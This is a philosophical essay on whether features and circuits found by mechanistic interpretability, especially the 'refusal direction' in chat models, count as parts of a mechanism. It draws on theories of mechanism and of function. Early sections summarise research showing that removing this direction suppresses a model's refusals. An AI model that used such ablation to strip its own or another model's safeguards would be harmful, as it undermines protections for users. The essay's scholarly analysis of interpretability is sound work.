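# Features and Circuits Defined by Their Function as Parts of a Mechanism

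## The question and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that looks inside trained neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. Researchers often name what they find there by what it does, as in "induction head" or "refusal direction". In the philosophy of science, "mechanistic" has a fairly definite meaning. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system, what they do and how they are organised. It is unclear whether an item that researchers know by its effect can be one of those parts.

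Refusal in chat models, which are language models trained to hold conversations and decline some requests, is a simple example. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that each of 13 openly available chat models has a single direction, roughly a fixed pattern across its internal numbers, that governs refusal. Removing the pattern makes the model refuse less, and adding more of it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. Suppose a researcher calls this pattern "the refusal feature" and, when asked why the model declined a certain request, answers that the refusal feature was active. Has the researcher found a part of the model, or just given another name to the fact that it refuses?

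Arditi and colleagues chose their "refusal direction" for its effect on refusals, and named it for that effect. They ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the internal numbers over each set, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them one candidate for every layer of the network at each of several positions in the text. They then tested the candidates and kept the one that did most to lower and raise refusals while changing little else. They call "refusal direction" a "functional description", concede that the meaning of the direction remains unclear, and allow that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that has a straightforward reading.

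In a stock philosophical example of how such an explanation can fail, someone says that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a "hallucinogenic virtue." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), this redescribes the powder's capacity without explaining it. Unlike the virtue, the refusal direction can be specified as a list of numbers. But any list of numbers of the right length specifies a direction, so this is not enough to make the refusal direction part of a mechanism.

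### What a mechanism is

Many definitions of "mechanism" have appeared since the mid-1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a minimal one that philosophers have broadly adopted: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon.

The phenomenon is the behaviour of the whole system that someone wants to explain. It comes first because it determines which pieces of the system belong to the mechanism. Only the pieces whose activity contributes to the phenomenon are components, or working parts. An entity is a thing with properties that takes part in the mechanism, such as an ion channel in the membrane of a nerve cell, and an activity is what the entity does to bring about change, such as opening. Philosophers disagree about how far one can specify either without the other. The Open Encyclopedia of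 Cognitive Science illustrates organisation by contrasting a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of its grains' masses wherever they lie, with a mantle clock, where swapping the parts around changes what the clock does.

Under the minimal definition, a mechanism need not work regularly, serve a purpose or divide into neat modules. Its components may also be spread out, so a pattern across many numbers in a network could still be a component. But writers can read the definition's terms loosely or strictly to suit their purposes, and much depends on how strictly they read "part".

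Mechanistic explanations answer two kinds of question, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates with episodic memory, the memory of past events. "How do children develop the capacity for episodic recall?" is a question about earlier causes, including the growth of the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex (two brain regions) and the way parents and children interact. An *etiological* explanation answers this kind of question. "How do human beings encode episodic memories?" is a question about what happens inside a person during encoding. A *constitutive* explanation answers it by dividing the capacity among working parts and describing how they are arranged. For a chat model, the etiological question is how training produced a system that refuses, and the constitutive question is how the trained system gets from a request to a refusal.

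The two kinds of explanation have different standards. Smoking explains lung cancer etiologically even if the speaker doesn't know the steps in between. By the same standard, "the model refused because its activity along this direction was high" might pass as an etiological explanation of a single refusal, provided the activity made the difference. A constitutive explanation has to supply some information about internal causal structure. The ideal gas law doesn't meet this standard, because it describes how gases expand when heated but leaves out the molecules needed to explain why.

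Interpretability researchers usually want the constitutive kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) holds that the field ultimately seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives a definition of "mechanism" close to the minimal one: the organisation of a model's activations, of its representational units, or of the transformations applied to them, that together produce a particular behaviour.

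### Networks, features and circuits

A language model takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. Its *weights* are numbers that training sets and that stay the same from one input to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes on the way from a given input to the output. The computation passes through a stack of *layers*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a running list of $d$ numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to that list. With $h_\ell$ for the list after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling,

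$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The first added term is the combined output of the layer's *attention heads*, which move information between token positions. The second is the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

Since $h_\ell$ has $d$ numbers, one can treat it as a point in a $d$-dimensional space, the *activation space*. A *direction* in that space is a list $\hat r$ of $d$ numbers with length 1, and the amount of the direction present in an activation is the dot product $\hat r^\top h$. For example, with $d = 2$, the amount of the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the activation $(2, 1)$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. To remove the direction, one subtracts twice $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the activation, which changes both of its numbers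 and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$.

Researchers took an interest in directions because single neurons, the individual units of an MLP, often respond to several unrelated things. But directions are harder to pick out than attention heads. Engineers fix the attention heads when they design a network, so the third head of the tenth layer is the same item whatever it turns out to do. The residual stream has infinitely many directions, and, as Barez and colleagues point out, nothing in the architecture favours one over another. A researcher needs a reason to single one out, and that reason is very often an effect the direction has. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call it strange that everybody can inspect the weights to full precision, yet researchers have to posit the unseen features that are supposed to explain the behaviour,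 much as physicists posited subatomic particles.

The word *feature* has no settled meaning. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it may refer to any of several internal items: a neuron, a linear direction, an element learned by a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions), or a node in a circuit. Williams and colleagues add that people also use "feature" for a property of the input, such as being a curve or expressing positive sentiment. They recommend philosophers' distinction between the *vehicle*, which is the internal item that does the representing, and the *content*, which is what it represents. In the refusal case, the vehicle is a particular vector. Its content is unsettled, and refusal and harm are both candidates.

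An older paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), compares features to the cells of an organism. The comparison makes features seem somewhat more independent of their function than they are. A biologist can see where a cell ends without knowing what the cell does, but Barez and colleagues define a feature partly by its causal effect, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts, and is causally relevant to, the presence or expression of a concept.

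A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular task. Its nodes can be heads, MLP blocks or features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. In one of the two lines of circuit research that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers also judge circuits by their function. They define a capability by a set of queries that exercise it, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that set. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim of the whole field as intelligible descriptions of "functional modules".

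### Interventions and what they leave open

To find out what an internal item does, researchers intervene on it by changing its value and observing the effect. *Ablation* removes the item, and *patching* replaces its value (*Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, 2024). In the version of patching that *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses, the new value comes from an earlier run on a different input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, one whose correct answer is, say, "Paris", and saves the activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, on which the model does worse. The third repeats the corrupted prompt with one component's activation restored from the clean run. If the probability of "Paris" is higher in the third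 run than in the second, the component matters for that answer.

One such experiment can show that an item matters, but little more. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance, which means that changing an item changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the particular job the item does. In an example they borrow from neuroscience, suddenly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain impairs its singing at once, but a permanent lesion of the region impairs it only temporarily. The sudden silencing had also disrupted circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself contributes.

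Later work on refusal found the same gap. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extracted two directions from each of three chat models, a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the very end of the prompt. Adding either one makes the models refuse, so anyone who looked only at refusals would have given both directions the same name. In a second task, the prompt goes on to ask whether the instruction could cause harm. For a harmless instruction, such as one about how to kill the lights in a room, the model ordinarily replies "No". Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the reply towards yes, while adding the refusal direction still gave "No".

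Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance, from hate speech to requests too vague to answer. In the model whose geometry they described in detail, the typical similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding any of them still raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportion, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. It is therefore wrong to speak of "*the* refusal feature", because many distinct directions fit the description "direction that makes the model refuse when one adds it". That description also doesn't identify which of them the model ordinarily uses.

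### The argument

The worry about the refusal feature generalises into an argument. No single author has made the argument in this form, but its premises draw on positions that people hold.

1. A mechanistic explanation must name parts as well as what they do.
2. A part must be identifiable apart from the contribution that the explanation cites it for.
3. Researchers identify features and circuits only by that contribution.
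4. So features and circuits are not parts, and explanations that cite them are not mechanistic.

The argument has a gap. Premise 2 is about what people *could* identify in some other way, while premise 3 is about how they *do* identify it, so the conclusion follows only if premise 3 means that no other way exists. The conclusion is also too broad. An explanation might cite a feature alongside undisputed parts such as attention heads or weights, so the conclusion applies only to explanations that rest on features and circuits alone.

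Premise 1 comes almost directly from the minimal definition. Anyone who accepts it will regard the statement "something detects harm, and something else then triggers a refusal" as incomplete until someone finds the parts that do these two things. Rejecting it means holding that dividing a capacity into simpler capacities is enough for a mechanistic explanation. In that case, the argument doesn't threaten features, whether or not the other premises are true.

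The philosopher Stuart Glennan set a stronger requirement than Premise 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him from 1996 as saying that parts must have a "robustness and reality apart from their place within that mechanism", so that one could in principle take a part out and study it in another context. An ion channel can meet that standard, but a direction in activation space would have difficulty, since outside the network it is only a list of numbers. The encyclopedia suggests that the requirement may be too strong even for some short-lived parts of biochemical mechanisms. It also reports a rival view, on which the activities are picked out first and the parts are whatever makes an intelligible contribution to the phenomenon. Premise 2 requires only a second way of picking the item out. Those who accept it need to give one for every feature they cite, while those who reject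 it can keep the functional label but still need to show that the item really makes the contribution.

Premise 3 is a claim about research practice, and it looks too strong as a generalization. An induction head has a functional name, but it can also be identified by its layer and number. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) allows any network component involved in computing an output to count as an entity in a mechanism. That would include every head, though whether a direction is a "component" is the original question again. Even the refusal direction can be identified in more than one way. Arditi and colleagues computed their candidate directions from the difference between harmful and harmless *inputs*, and used refusals only to choose among them. The second task of Zhao and colleagues provides a further test that does not count refusals of the request itself. A defender of the premise can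 reply that coordinates pick out a direction as map coordinates pick out a patch of ground, whether or not it has a boundary, and that the effect on refusals is still the only reason anyone took this direction to be a part. If the reply succeeds, a feature label may still be useful for predicting and controlling a model, but it explains refusals no better than the powder's virtue explains hallucinations. If it fails, each item has to be judged separately, on whatever evidence there is beyond the effect that gave it its name.

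## How entities and activities are defined through each other

Premise 2 requires a way to identify a part without relying on its contribution to the phenomenon. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) seem to rule this out in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, one of the founding accounts of mechanisms. They call entities and activities "correlatives" and hold that the two depend on each other. If nobody can say what a sodium channel is without mentioning what it does, or what it does without mentioning sodium channels, then trying to identify the part by itself looks like a mistake.

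### Two kinds of component

Their definition of a mechanism is stricter than the minimal one because it requires the entities and activities to be organised so that they regularly produce a certain end state from a certain starting state.

Machamer and colleagues insist on both entities and activities in reply to two groups of philosophers. Substantivalists recognise only entities and their properties, and treat an activity as a series of changes in those properties. Machamer and colleagues object that this leaves out how one change brings about the next. They add that capacities can't replace activities, because we know that aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches only if we know that it relieves them. Process ontologists try to reduce entities to processes. The paper's reply is that neurobiology and molecular biology contain no known activity that isn't the activity of some entity.

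The aspirin example is about the capacity, not aspirin itself, which a chemist can identify by its molecular structure without knowing anything about headaches.

Entities and activities depend on each other. An entity's properties determine what it can do. For example, a neurotransmitter binds to a receptor because of the structure and charges of the two molecules. An activity also determines what types of entity could perform it. Two DNA bases form a hydrogen bond only if they have the right geometry and weak charges in the right places. Both claims are about types of thing and what is possible for them. Knowing the activity limits the candidates, but it isn't enough to identify which one is performing the activity in a given cell.

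Machamer and colleagues distinguish entities in the traditional way, by their properties and their location in space and time. They distinguish activities by location, rate, duration, direction, energy requirements and range, and by the types of entity and property involved. The criteria for activities therefore refer to entities, but the criteria for entities don't refer to activities, so the mutual dependence is weaker than the word "correlatives" suggests.

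On their account, a function is the role that an entity or activity plays in a mechanism. They dislike saying that the heart "has" the function of pumping blood, as if the function were one more property of the heart. Seeing pumping as a function means seeing it as a component of a mechanism that matters in some wider context, here the delivery of oxygen and nutrients to the body. A heart pumping salt water on a laboratory bench would still be pumping, but it would not be delivering oxygen to a body.

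"What it does" can therefore mean the activity, such as pumping, or the contribution, such as supplying the body with oxygen. Under Premise 2, a part cannot be identified only by its contribution, but it can be identified by an activity that one could recognise without knowing what it contributes.

### How a sodium channel opens

Their main worked example is depolarisation, a positive change in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. At rest, the inside of the cell is at roughly −70 millivolts relative to the outside. During depolarisation it rises to a peak of roughly +50 because positively charged sodium ions enter through channels in the membrane. Each channel is a protein, and two features of its structure matter most. One, which biologists call the "voltage gate", is a corkscrew-shaped stretch (an alpha helix) with evenly spaced positive charges. The other, the "pore lining", is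 a hairpin turn with its own arrangement of charges.

The process starts when a depolarisation spreading along the cell reaches the channel and repels the positive charges in the helix. The helix turns, which opens a pore through the membrane. The protein bends as a result and moves the hairpins into the pore. The charges on the hairpins make the pore selective for sodium. Sodium ions then move into the cell by diffusion and electrical attraction, and the inside becomes less negative and eventually positive.

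"Voltage gate", "pore lining" and "refusal direction" are all functional names. But biologists can also describe the first two by their shape and charge, which helps to explain how they work. The helix turns because depolarisation repels its positive charges. An uncharged helix of the same shape would not be repelled. From the activity alone, someone could infer that something in the membrane responds to voltage and so probably carries a charge, but many structures would fit that description.

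Machamer and colleagues say that one can't properly understand the channel's activity in isolation from its role in generating action potentials, the electrical pulses that nerve cells send. Their claim is about understanding the activity, so it's compatible with describing the helix in full before anyone knows what the channel is for.

### Three things that "conversion" could mean

Machamer and colleagues describe entities and activities as interdependent. Saying that one converts into the other would be less clear, even if they determine each other, because "conversion" could refer to at least three relations that have little in common.

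**An activity can be broken down into smaller entities and activities.** A description of how cells make proteins may treat transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA, as a single activity. A more detailed description replaces it with the activities of many molecules. Machamer and colleagues make this point, and Povich and Craver use the same idea to define levels in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*. Let $S$ be a system engaged in some behaviour $\psi$, and let $X$ be something engaged in an activity $\varphi$. Then $X$'s $\varphi$-ing is at a lower mechanistic level than $S$'s $\psi$-ing if and only if $X$ and its $\varphi$-ing are a component part and activity in $S$'s $\psi$-ing. $X$'s $\varphi$-ing can in turn be decomposed into the organised activities of still smaller parts.

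Levels in this sense apply only within a single mechanism. It makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi are at a higher level than horses, because the two aren't components of the same mechanism. Size doesn't define the levels, although a part can't be larger than the whole.

The definition also shows why "conversion" is misleading here. At the higher level there is an entity engaged in an activity, and at the lower level there are several entities engaged in activities, so an activity never turns into an entity. The lower level also doesn't produce the higher one because, as Povich and Craver point out, the organised parts taken together are the same thing as the acting whole under another description. In *Levels*, Craver gives an example of mistaking this relation for production. An early edition of a cookbook apparently explained that a microwave oven excites the molecules in soup, which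 rub together and heat the soup by friction. But the soup's temperature consists in the average kinetic energy of its molecules, so the soup is already hotter once they move faster, without a further step of friction.

Machamer and colleagues state that mechanisms nest, with a whole mechanism serving as one component of a larger one. The activation of the sodium channel is a component of depolarisation, which is a component of chemical signalling between nerve cells, which is a component of most higher-level mechanisms in the central nervous system. Calling the smaller mechanism an *entity* for this reason is an interpretation of their view, and it conflicts with how other philosophers use the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that entities are not mechanisms, because a mechanism has to be doing something. Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, argues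 that a stopped watch is therefore not a mechanism. In 2002, however, Stuart Glennan described mechanisms as things or objects, including watches and cells. It is safer to say that the channel is an entity and that the mechanism is the channel at work.

The synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another, comes closest to being an entity made by its activity. It consists of the end of one cell, a receiving part of another, and the gap between them. According to Craver, it isn't a cell, part of a cell, or composed of cells. Its pieces form a single object because their behaviour is organised. The first cell releases transmitter molecules, which cross the gap and act on the second.

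**An activity produces a new entity, which acts at the next stage.** Transcription produces messenger RNA, whose bases then form hydrogen bonds with those of another kind of RNA. This bonding puts a protein's building blocks in order. Machamer and colleagues explicitly say that activities yield new products. Calling this the conversion of an activity into an entity is again an interpretation, and a poor one, because it confuses a cause with its effect. Transcription creates the molecule, but the molecule has its own chemical structure and outlasts the process.

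Only the synapse poses a problem for premise 2, because its boundary depends on what happens inside it. Channels and messenger RNA can be described independently of their place in the larger mechanism.

### Is the circle vicious?

Suppose that someone defines a gate as whatever does the gating, and gating as whatever a gate does. Neither definition helps a person who understands neither word. The situation resembles a pair of equations,

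$$x = 2y, \qquad y = \tfrac{x}{2},$$

which look like two conditions but are the same one written twice. Infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy them. One further fact that doesn't come from the pair, such as $x + y = 9$, is enough to fix both numbers, at 6 and 3. Mutual definition is harmless in the same way if there is some independent information about either side.

A biologist can understand repelling without knowing about the sodium channel, because positive charges repel each other in many settings that have nothing to do with nerve cells. Machamer and colleagues describe how explanations "bottom out" in entities and activities that a field accepts as unproblematic. In molecular biology and molecular neurobiology, the entities are large and small molecules and ions. The activities fall into four types: geometrico-mechanical (fitting, turning, pushing), electro-chemical (attracting,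 repelling, bonding), energetic (such as diffusion) and electro-magnetic (such as the conduction of nerve impulses). Researchers can define "voltage gate" and "gating" through each other and still explain something if they then describe both in terms of these entities and activities.

This defence has limits. Where a field stops explaining depends partly on its interests and training and changes over time, so a field might stop at "gating" because nobody in it asks how gating works. An explanation in accepted terms can also be wrong. Machamer and colleagues illustrate this second limit with an episode from the history of research on protein synthesis, which also shows how people learn about entities through activities.

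Proteins are chains of amino acids in a particular order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make them. It showed where the energy came from and where in the cell the assembly took place, but it had no step that would put the amino acids in order. James Watson included such a step in his diagram of February 1954. He adapted an idea of the physicist George Gamow and proposed that RNA has holes whose shapes depend on the surrounding bases, and that each kind of amino acid fits into its own kind of hole. He had named entities and an activity that could have put the amino acids in order, and fitting is a very easy activity to understand. But researchers found that the RNA of ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA was concentrated, had very similar base sequences in different species, while the species' DNA sequences were very different. Since the holes would also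 have been similar, they could hardly account for the differences between the species' proteins.

Francis Crick then reasoned from an activity to an entity. The bases in nucleic acids are well suited to hydrogen bonding, so he postulated molecules, now known as transfer RNAs, that would bring the amino acids into place through such bonds. At first, transfer RNAs were known only by their supposed job. Machamer and colleagues recommend the general strategy of looking for kinds of entity that can perform the kind of activity a task needs, or for kinds of activity that a known kind of entity can perform.

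None of this implies that a transfer RNA exists only through its function. Crick's route to the molecule depended on him and the evidence he had, and researchers could later describe the molecule chemically. The same kind of reasoning led to the holes, which did not exist. A functional description can help researchers search for a part without guaranteeing that the part exists, so we can conclude very little about premise 2 from how researchers first picked out an item.

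Stathis Psillos, another philosopher of science, has objected that entities can exist without engaging in any activity. Kaiser agrees, but adds that an entity can be a *component* of a mechanism only if it takes part in an activity at least once while the mechanism runs. In muscle contraction, for example, a structure inside the muscle fibre releases calcium ions when an electrical signal arrives, and it counts as a component even though it does not release them during the later stages. A component can also take part by being acted on, as a molecule does when another binds to it. The calcium-releasing structure would still exist if the muscle never contracted, but it would not be part of a mechanism for contraction.

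### Interactions as a rival to activities

Some philosophers doubt that activities belong in the account. On Glennan's early view, mechanisms consist of parts that *interact*, and two parts interact when a change in one brings about a change in the other. On this view, entities and their properties are enough. Kaiser separates the dispute into three theses that Machamer and colleagues accept: activities can't be reduced to the properties of entities (irreducibility), entities and activities in a mechanism necessarily exist together and determine each other (interdependency), and neither is more basic than the other (parity).

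Much of the disagreement concerns the words "brings about" in Glennan's definition, which James Tabery called a black box that only activities could open. When a channel in the calcium store opens and the calcium ions end up elsewhere, the word "releasing" is supposed to tell us how the first change led to the second. Phillip Torres replied that this is a problem for scientists to solve in the laboratory. Torres seems right that a verb doesn't supply the details, since "releasing" is informative only to someone who already knows how ions leave a store. Critics also complain that those who favour activities have never satisfactorily analysed what makes an activity productive.

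Glennan's definition has trouble with cases in which one entity changes by itself, such as a protein changing shape or a chemical bond breaking. Tabery favours activities but thinks that such cases still involve interactions at a lower level. Kaiser answers that interactions among a protein's parts don't add a second entity alongside the protein. She also gives the example of an ion channel that has to *stay* open for a certain time. Staying open contributes to the electrical signal, but it is hard to describe as one change that brings about another. This case is almost as awkward for Machamer and colleagues, who define activities as producers of change.

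Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson defended activities in 2013, and Kaiser sets out several of their arguments. One is that scientists describe mechanisms with both nouns and verbs, and much of their successful work consists of studying and manipulating activities. Another is that people say a neurotransmitter binds to a receptor, and almost never that it changes from being unbound to being bound, or that it manifests its capacity for bonding. Illari and Williamson also point out that an activity can involve any number of entities, while a disposition belongs to just one, so an account built from entities and dispositions needs an enormous number of dispositions to cover what a few activities would.

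Kaiser has some sympathy with the first two arguments but thinks an opponent could read scientific practice as the study of objects and how their properties change. She is not persuaded by the third because, even if dispositions are more numerous, she sees no reason why many items in a few general categories should be worse than an extra category. The arguments from practice and language seem to support using verbs in explanations better than they support a separate category of being.

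Glennan's later position is between the two. He now speaks of activities and accepts that entities and activities depend on each other, but he denies that they are distinct categories, because he thinks distinct categories could not depend on each other in this way. Kaiser doubts that Glennan can then treat them as equals, since activities would still reduce to changes in entities.

Premise 2 doesn't depend on whether activities reduce to changes in the properties of entities. If they do, a functional label is shorthand for such changes, and someone still has to say which entity undergoes them. If they don't, every activity still requires an entity with properties that enable it to act. Either way, a description such as "something here triggers refusal" doesn't identify the entity.

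### Parts by contribution and parts one could remove

In the paper where he first defined mechanisms, Glennan also required, as quoted earlier, that one could in principle take a part out of its mechanism and study it in another context. Some entities plainly meet this requirement. Kaiser's example is ATPases, proteins that transport ions across membranes. They occur in many mechanisms in many organisms and keep their properties when biologists study them in isolation. She allows that most components may be stable and robust in this way, but doesn't think robustness is what makes something a component.

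The opposing view starts from intelligible contributions to the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes it to Haugeland (1998), to Machamer and colleagues, and to Kaiser and Krickel (2017). The motivation is that an object has far too many pieces. Craver imagines cutting his dog Spike into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two equal midsections. These could be called parts of Spike, but they don't "cut Spike at his joints", and they don't help explain how he digests or runs. Craver returns to a criterion that Stuart Kauffman proposed in 1971. Given a view of what the system is doing, a proposed part counts if it and some of its causal consequences fit together with the other proposed parts to make the system behave that way.

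Visible boundaries do not settle which things are components of a mechanism. Kaiser points out that the mechanism of muscle contraction includes neurotransmitters outside the muscle fibre's membrane, and that the fibre contains many things that have nothing to do with contraction. She distinguishes the parts of a biological *object*, which depend on natural boundaries and on everything the object characteristically does, from the components of a *mechanism*, which depend on a single phenomenon. The same protein can therefore be a part of the cell and a component of the contraction mechanism for different reasons.

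Short-lived biochemical parts are the standard counterexample to Glennan's demand. When an enzyme acts on another molecule, the two bind briefly and then separate. The bound pair does something in the mechanism, but it's hardly a robust object that one could remove. The counterexample isn't decisive, because Glennan asked only that removal be possible *in principle*, and a chemist can bring the same two molecules together in a test tube. But it does show that durability and the ability to survive removal are doubtful conditions on being a part.

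A part can fail Glennan's test and still pass the weaker one in premise 2. However briefly the docked pair exists, a chemist can say which molecules compose it and how they fit together without mentioning what the reaction contributes to the cell. Similarly, the helix in the sodium channel would open nothing if it were cut out of the protein, but it would still have its sequence of amino acids.

Still, we may have less reason to expect such parts in some systems than in others. Herbert Simon used a parable of two watchmakers to argue that evolved systems are likely to consist of nearly independent components. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly and loses all the work at every interruption, while Hora builds stable sub-assemblies and loses only the one in progress. But Povich and Craver note that some mechanisms lack this structure. A regular network of simple nodes may have no nearly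 independent components between the individual nodes and the behaviour of the whole. We can't assume that a part posited at an intermediate scale in such a system has a natural boundary.

### What is left of premise 2

In premise 2, "part" can mean either the item itself or the item's standing as a working part of a certain mechanism. An item has that standing only because it contributes to the mechanism. If premise 2 were read as denying this, it would rule out sodium channels as well as features, so it must be about the item itself.

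On that reading, the premise is compatible with the claim that entities and activities are correlatives. It also holds, though barely, for the synapse, whose boundary depends on its activity. The two pieces of cell, the gap between them and the molecules that cross it still have locations and structures that an anatomist can describe.

But the premise is then too easy to satisfy. Every direction in a network's activation space has its list of numbers, and the four slabs of Spike have exact locations. What the slabs lack, and the voltage gate has, is a connection between the description and the job. Machamer and colleagues put that connection into their account when they said that entities engage in activities by virtue of certain of their properties. A better version of the premise would be:

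2′. A part must have properties that we can specify without mentioning its contribution, and those properties must help explain how it makes that contribution.

The hallucinogenic virtue fails 2′ because nobody can say anything about it except that it causes hallucinations, while the voltage gate meets 2′ because of its positive charges. Even those who pick out parts by their contributions have reason to accept 2′, since they require the contribution to be *intelligible*, and in biology that requires showing how things with such properties could do such a thing. The numbers that specify the refusal direction meet the first half of the condition. To meet the second half, researchers would have to show how the weights of later layers, applied to a pattern with those numbers, lead the model to refuse.

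## What it means to define a part by its function

Many parts, such as voltage gates, are named for the job they do. Premise 2′ allows such names as long as the part also has properties that help explain how it does that job. To apply this premise to features and circuits, we need to know what researchers mean when they say that an item "functions as" something. Philosophers interpret such claims in at least two ways, as describing either what the item contributes now or why it exists.

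### Role functions

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defined functions relative to an explanation. Let $S$ be a system with the capacity to $\psi$, let $X$ be a component of $S$, and let $A$ be an analysis of how $S$ manages to $\psi$. Then $X$ functions as a $\varphi$-er in $S$, relative to $A$, just in case

1. $X$ is capable of $\varphi$-ing in $S$, and
2. $A$ appropriately and adequately accounts for $S$'s capacity to $\psi$, in part by appealing to $X$'s capacity to $\varphi$ in $S$.

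In the usual example, $S$ is the circulatory system, $\psi$-ing is delivering oxygen and calories to the tissues, $X$ is the heart, and $\varphi$-ing is pumping blood. The heart functions as a pump because it can pump blood and because a good explanation of how the system delivers oxygen and calories includes that pumping. The heart's contribution to the delivery is its *role function*.

The definition doesn't explain why the heart is there, which an earlier account by Ernest Nagel tried to do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Nagel reasoned that vertebrates circulate their blood and could not do so without a heart, so they must have one. Artificial hearts are a problem for the second premise because they can circulate blood too. Cummins stopped trying to explain why the heart is there and considered only what it contributes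 to a capacity of the larger system.

Cummins also saw that some analyses are trivial. For him, an analysis is interesting to the extent that the capacities it cites are less sophisticated than the capacity it explains, differ from it in type, and have a complex organisation. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, objects that Cummins never says what "less sophisticated" or "different in type" means. Craver proposes treating $S$ as a mechanism and asking how $X$ fits into its organisation. The heart, for example, lies between particular veins and arteries, and its shape lets it work like a bellows. Order matters too, since blood has to pass through the lungs before the heart sends it to the rest of the body. Each such detail makes the claim about the heart's role more precise.

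Where an item is and when it acts are evidence for or against its having a role, since it can't fill the role if it is in the wrong place or acts too late. Biologists test roles by removing parts, moving them and substituting one for another. Ablation and patching are experiments of this general kind.

The distinction between an item's activity and its contribution comes in degrees, and Craver points out that Cummins's account leaves it unclear which of the two is the function. One could say that the heart

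- distributes oxygen and calories to the body,
- pumps blood through the circulatory system,
- expels blood, or
- contracts.

The first three descriptions are *contextual* because they mention things outside the heart. The heart can't expel blood if there is no blood, and expelling blood circulates it only if the vessels are arranged in the right way. "Contracts" is an *isolated* description of what the heart does by itself. Similarly, someone may know that spark plugs make sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine.

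"Refusal direction" is a very wide contextual description because it links a pattern in the middle of the network directly to the behaviour of the whole model. A narrower description would specify the pattern's effect on the parts that take it as input, such as raising the activity of certain units in the next layer. Researchers who have only the wide description are like someone who knows that the heart keeps tissues supplied with oxygen but doesn't know that it contracts.

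A *realiser* is the concrete item that fills a role in a given system. Craver, following the philosopher William Lycan, holds that whether something is a role or fills one depends on the level one starts from. In an explanation of circulation, the heart is the realiser and pumping is its role. In an explanation of pumping, the realisers are the heart's muscle cells, which contribute by contracting. Functional and structural descriptions therefore don't pick out two separate kinds of thing.

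### Selected functions

The other sense of "function" is about an item's history. In Larry Wright's 1973 formulation, the function of $X$ is $Z$ if $X$ is there because it does $Z$, and $Z$ is a consequence of $X$'s being there. Biologists use natural selection to explain why $X$ is there. Hearts pumped blood in our ancestors, which helped them survive and reproduce, and so we have hearts. On this account, pumping is the heart's *selected function*.

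Millikan (2021) compares her own version, "proper functions", with what she calls Cummins functions. She treats exaptations, traits that now do something other than what selection originally favoured them for, as a kind of Cummins function. On a third account, a function is a contribution to a goal. The Brains Blog's *Teleological Functions* (2021) presents this account, which its author developed with Justin Garson and Corey Maley, as an underappreciated alternative to the other two.

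The two main senses of "function" can assign different functions to the same item. Karen Neander's example is a heart so malformed that it can't pump. It still has the selected function of pumping, so it makes sense to say that it malfunctions. By Cummins's definition it doesn't have that function, and Cummins accepts this. Ron Amundson and George Lauder defend him by arguing that anatomists can still classify it as a heart by its structure and its correspondence to hearts in other animals, without appealing to a selected function.

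An item can also have a role that it wasn't selected for. *Functions and Mechanisms* (Craver, 2013) gives the example of an oncogene, a gene that contributes to cancer. It has a role in the mechanism of the disease, but presumably survived in spite of it. Craver also considers the NMDA receptor, a protein in the membrane of nerve cells that admits calcium when it binds the chemical glutamate and the cell is already depolarised. On the historical account, the first NMDA receptor had no function, although it may have worked exactly like its descendants.

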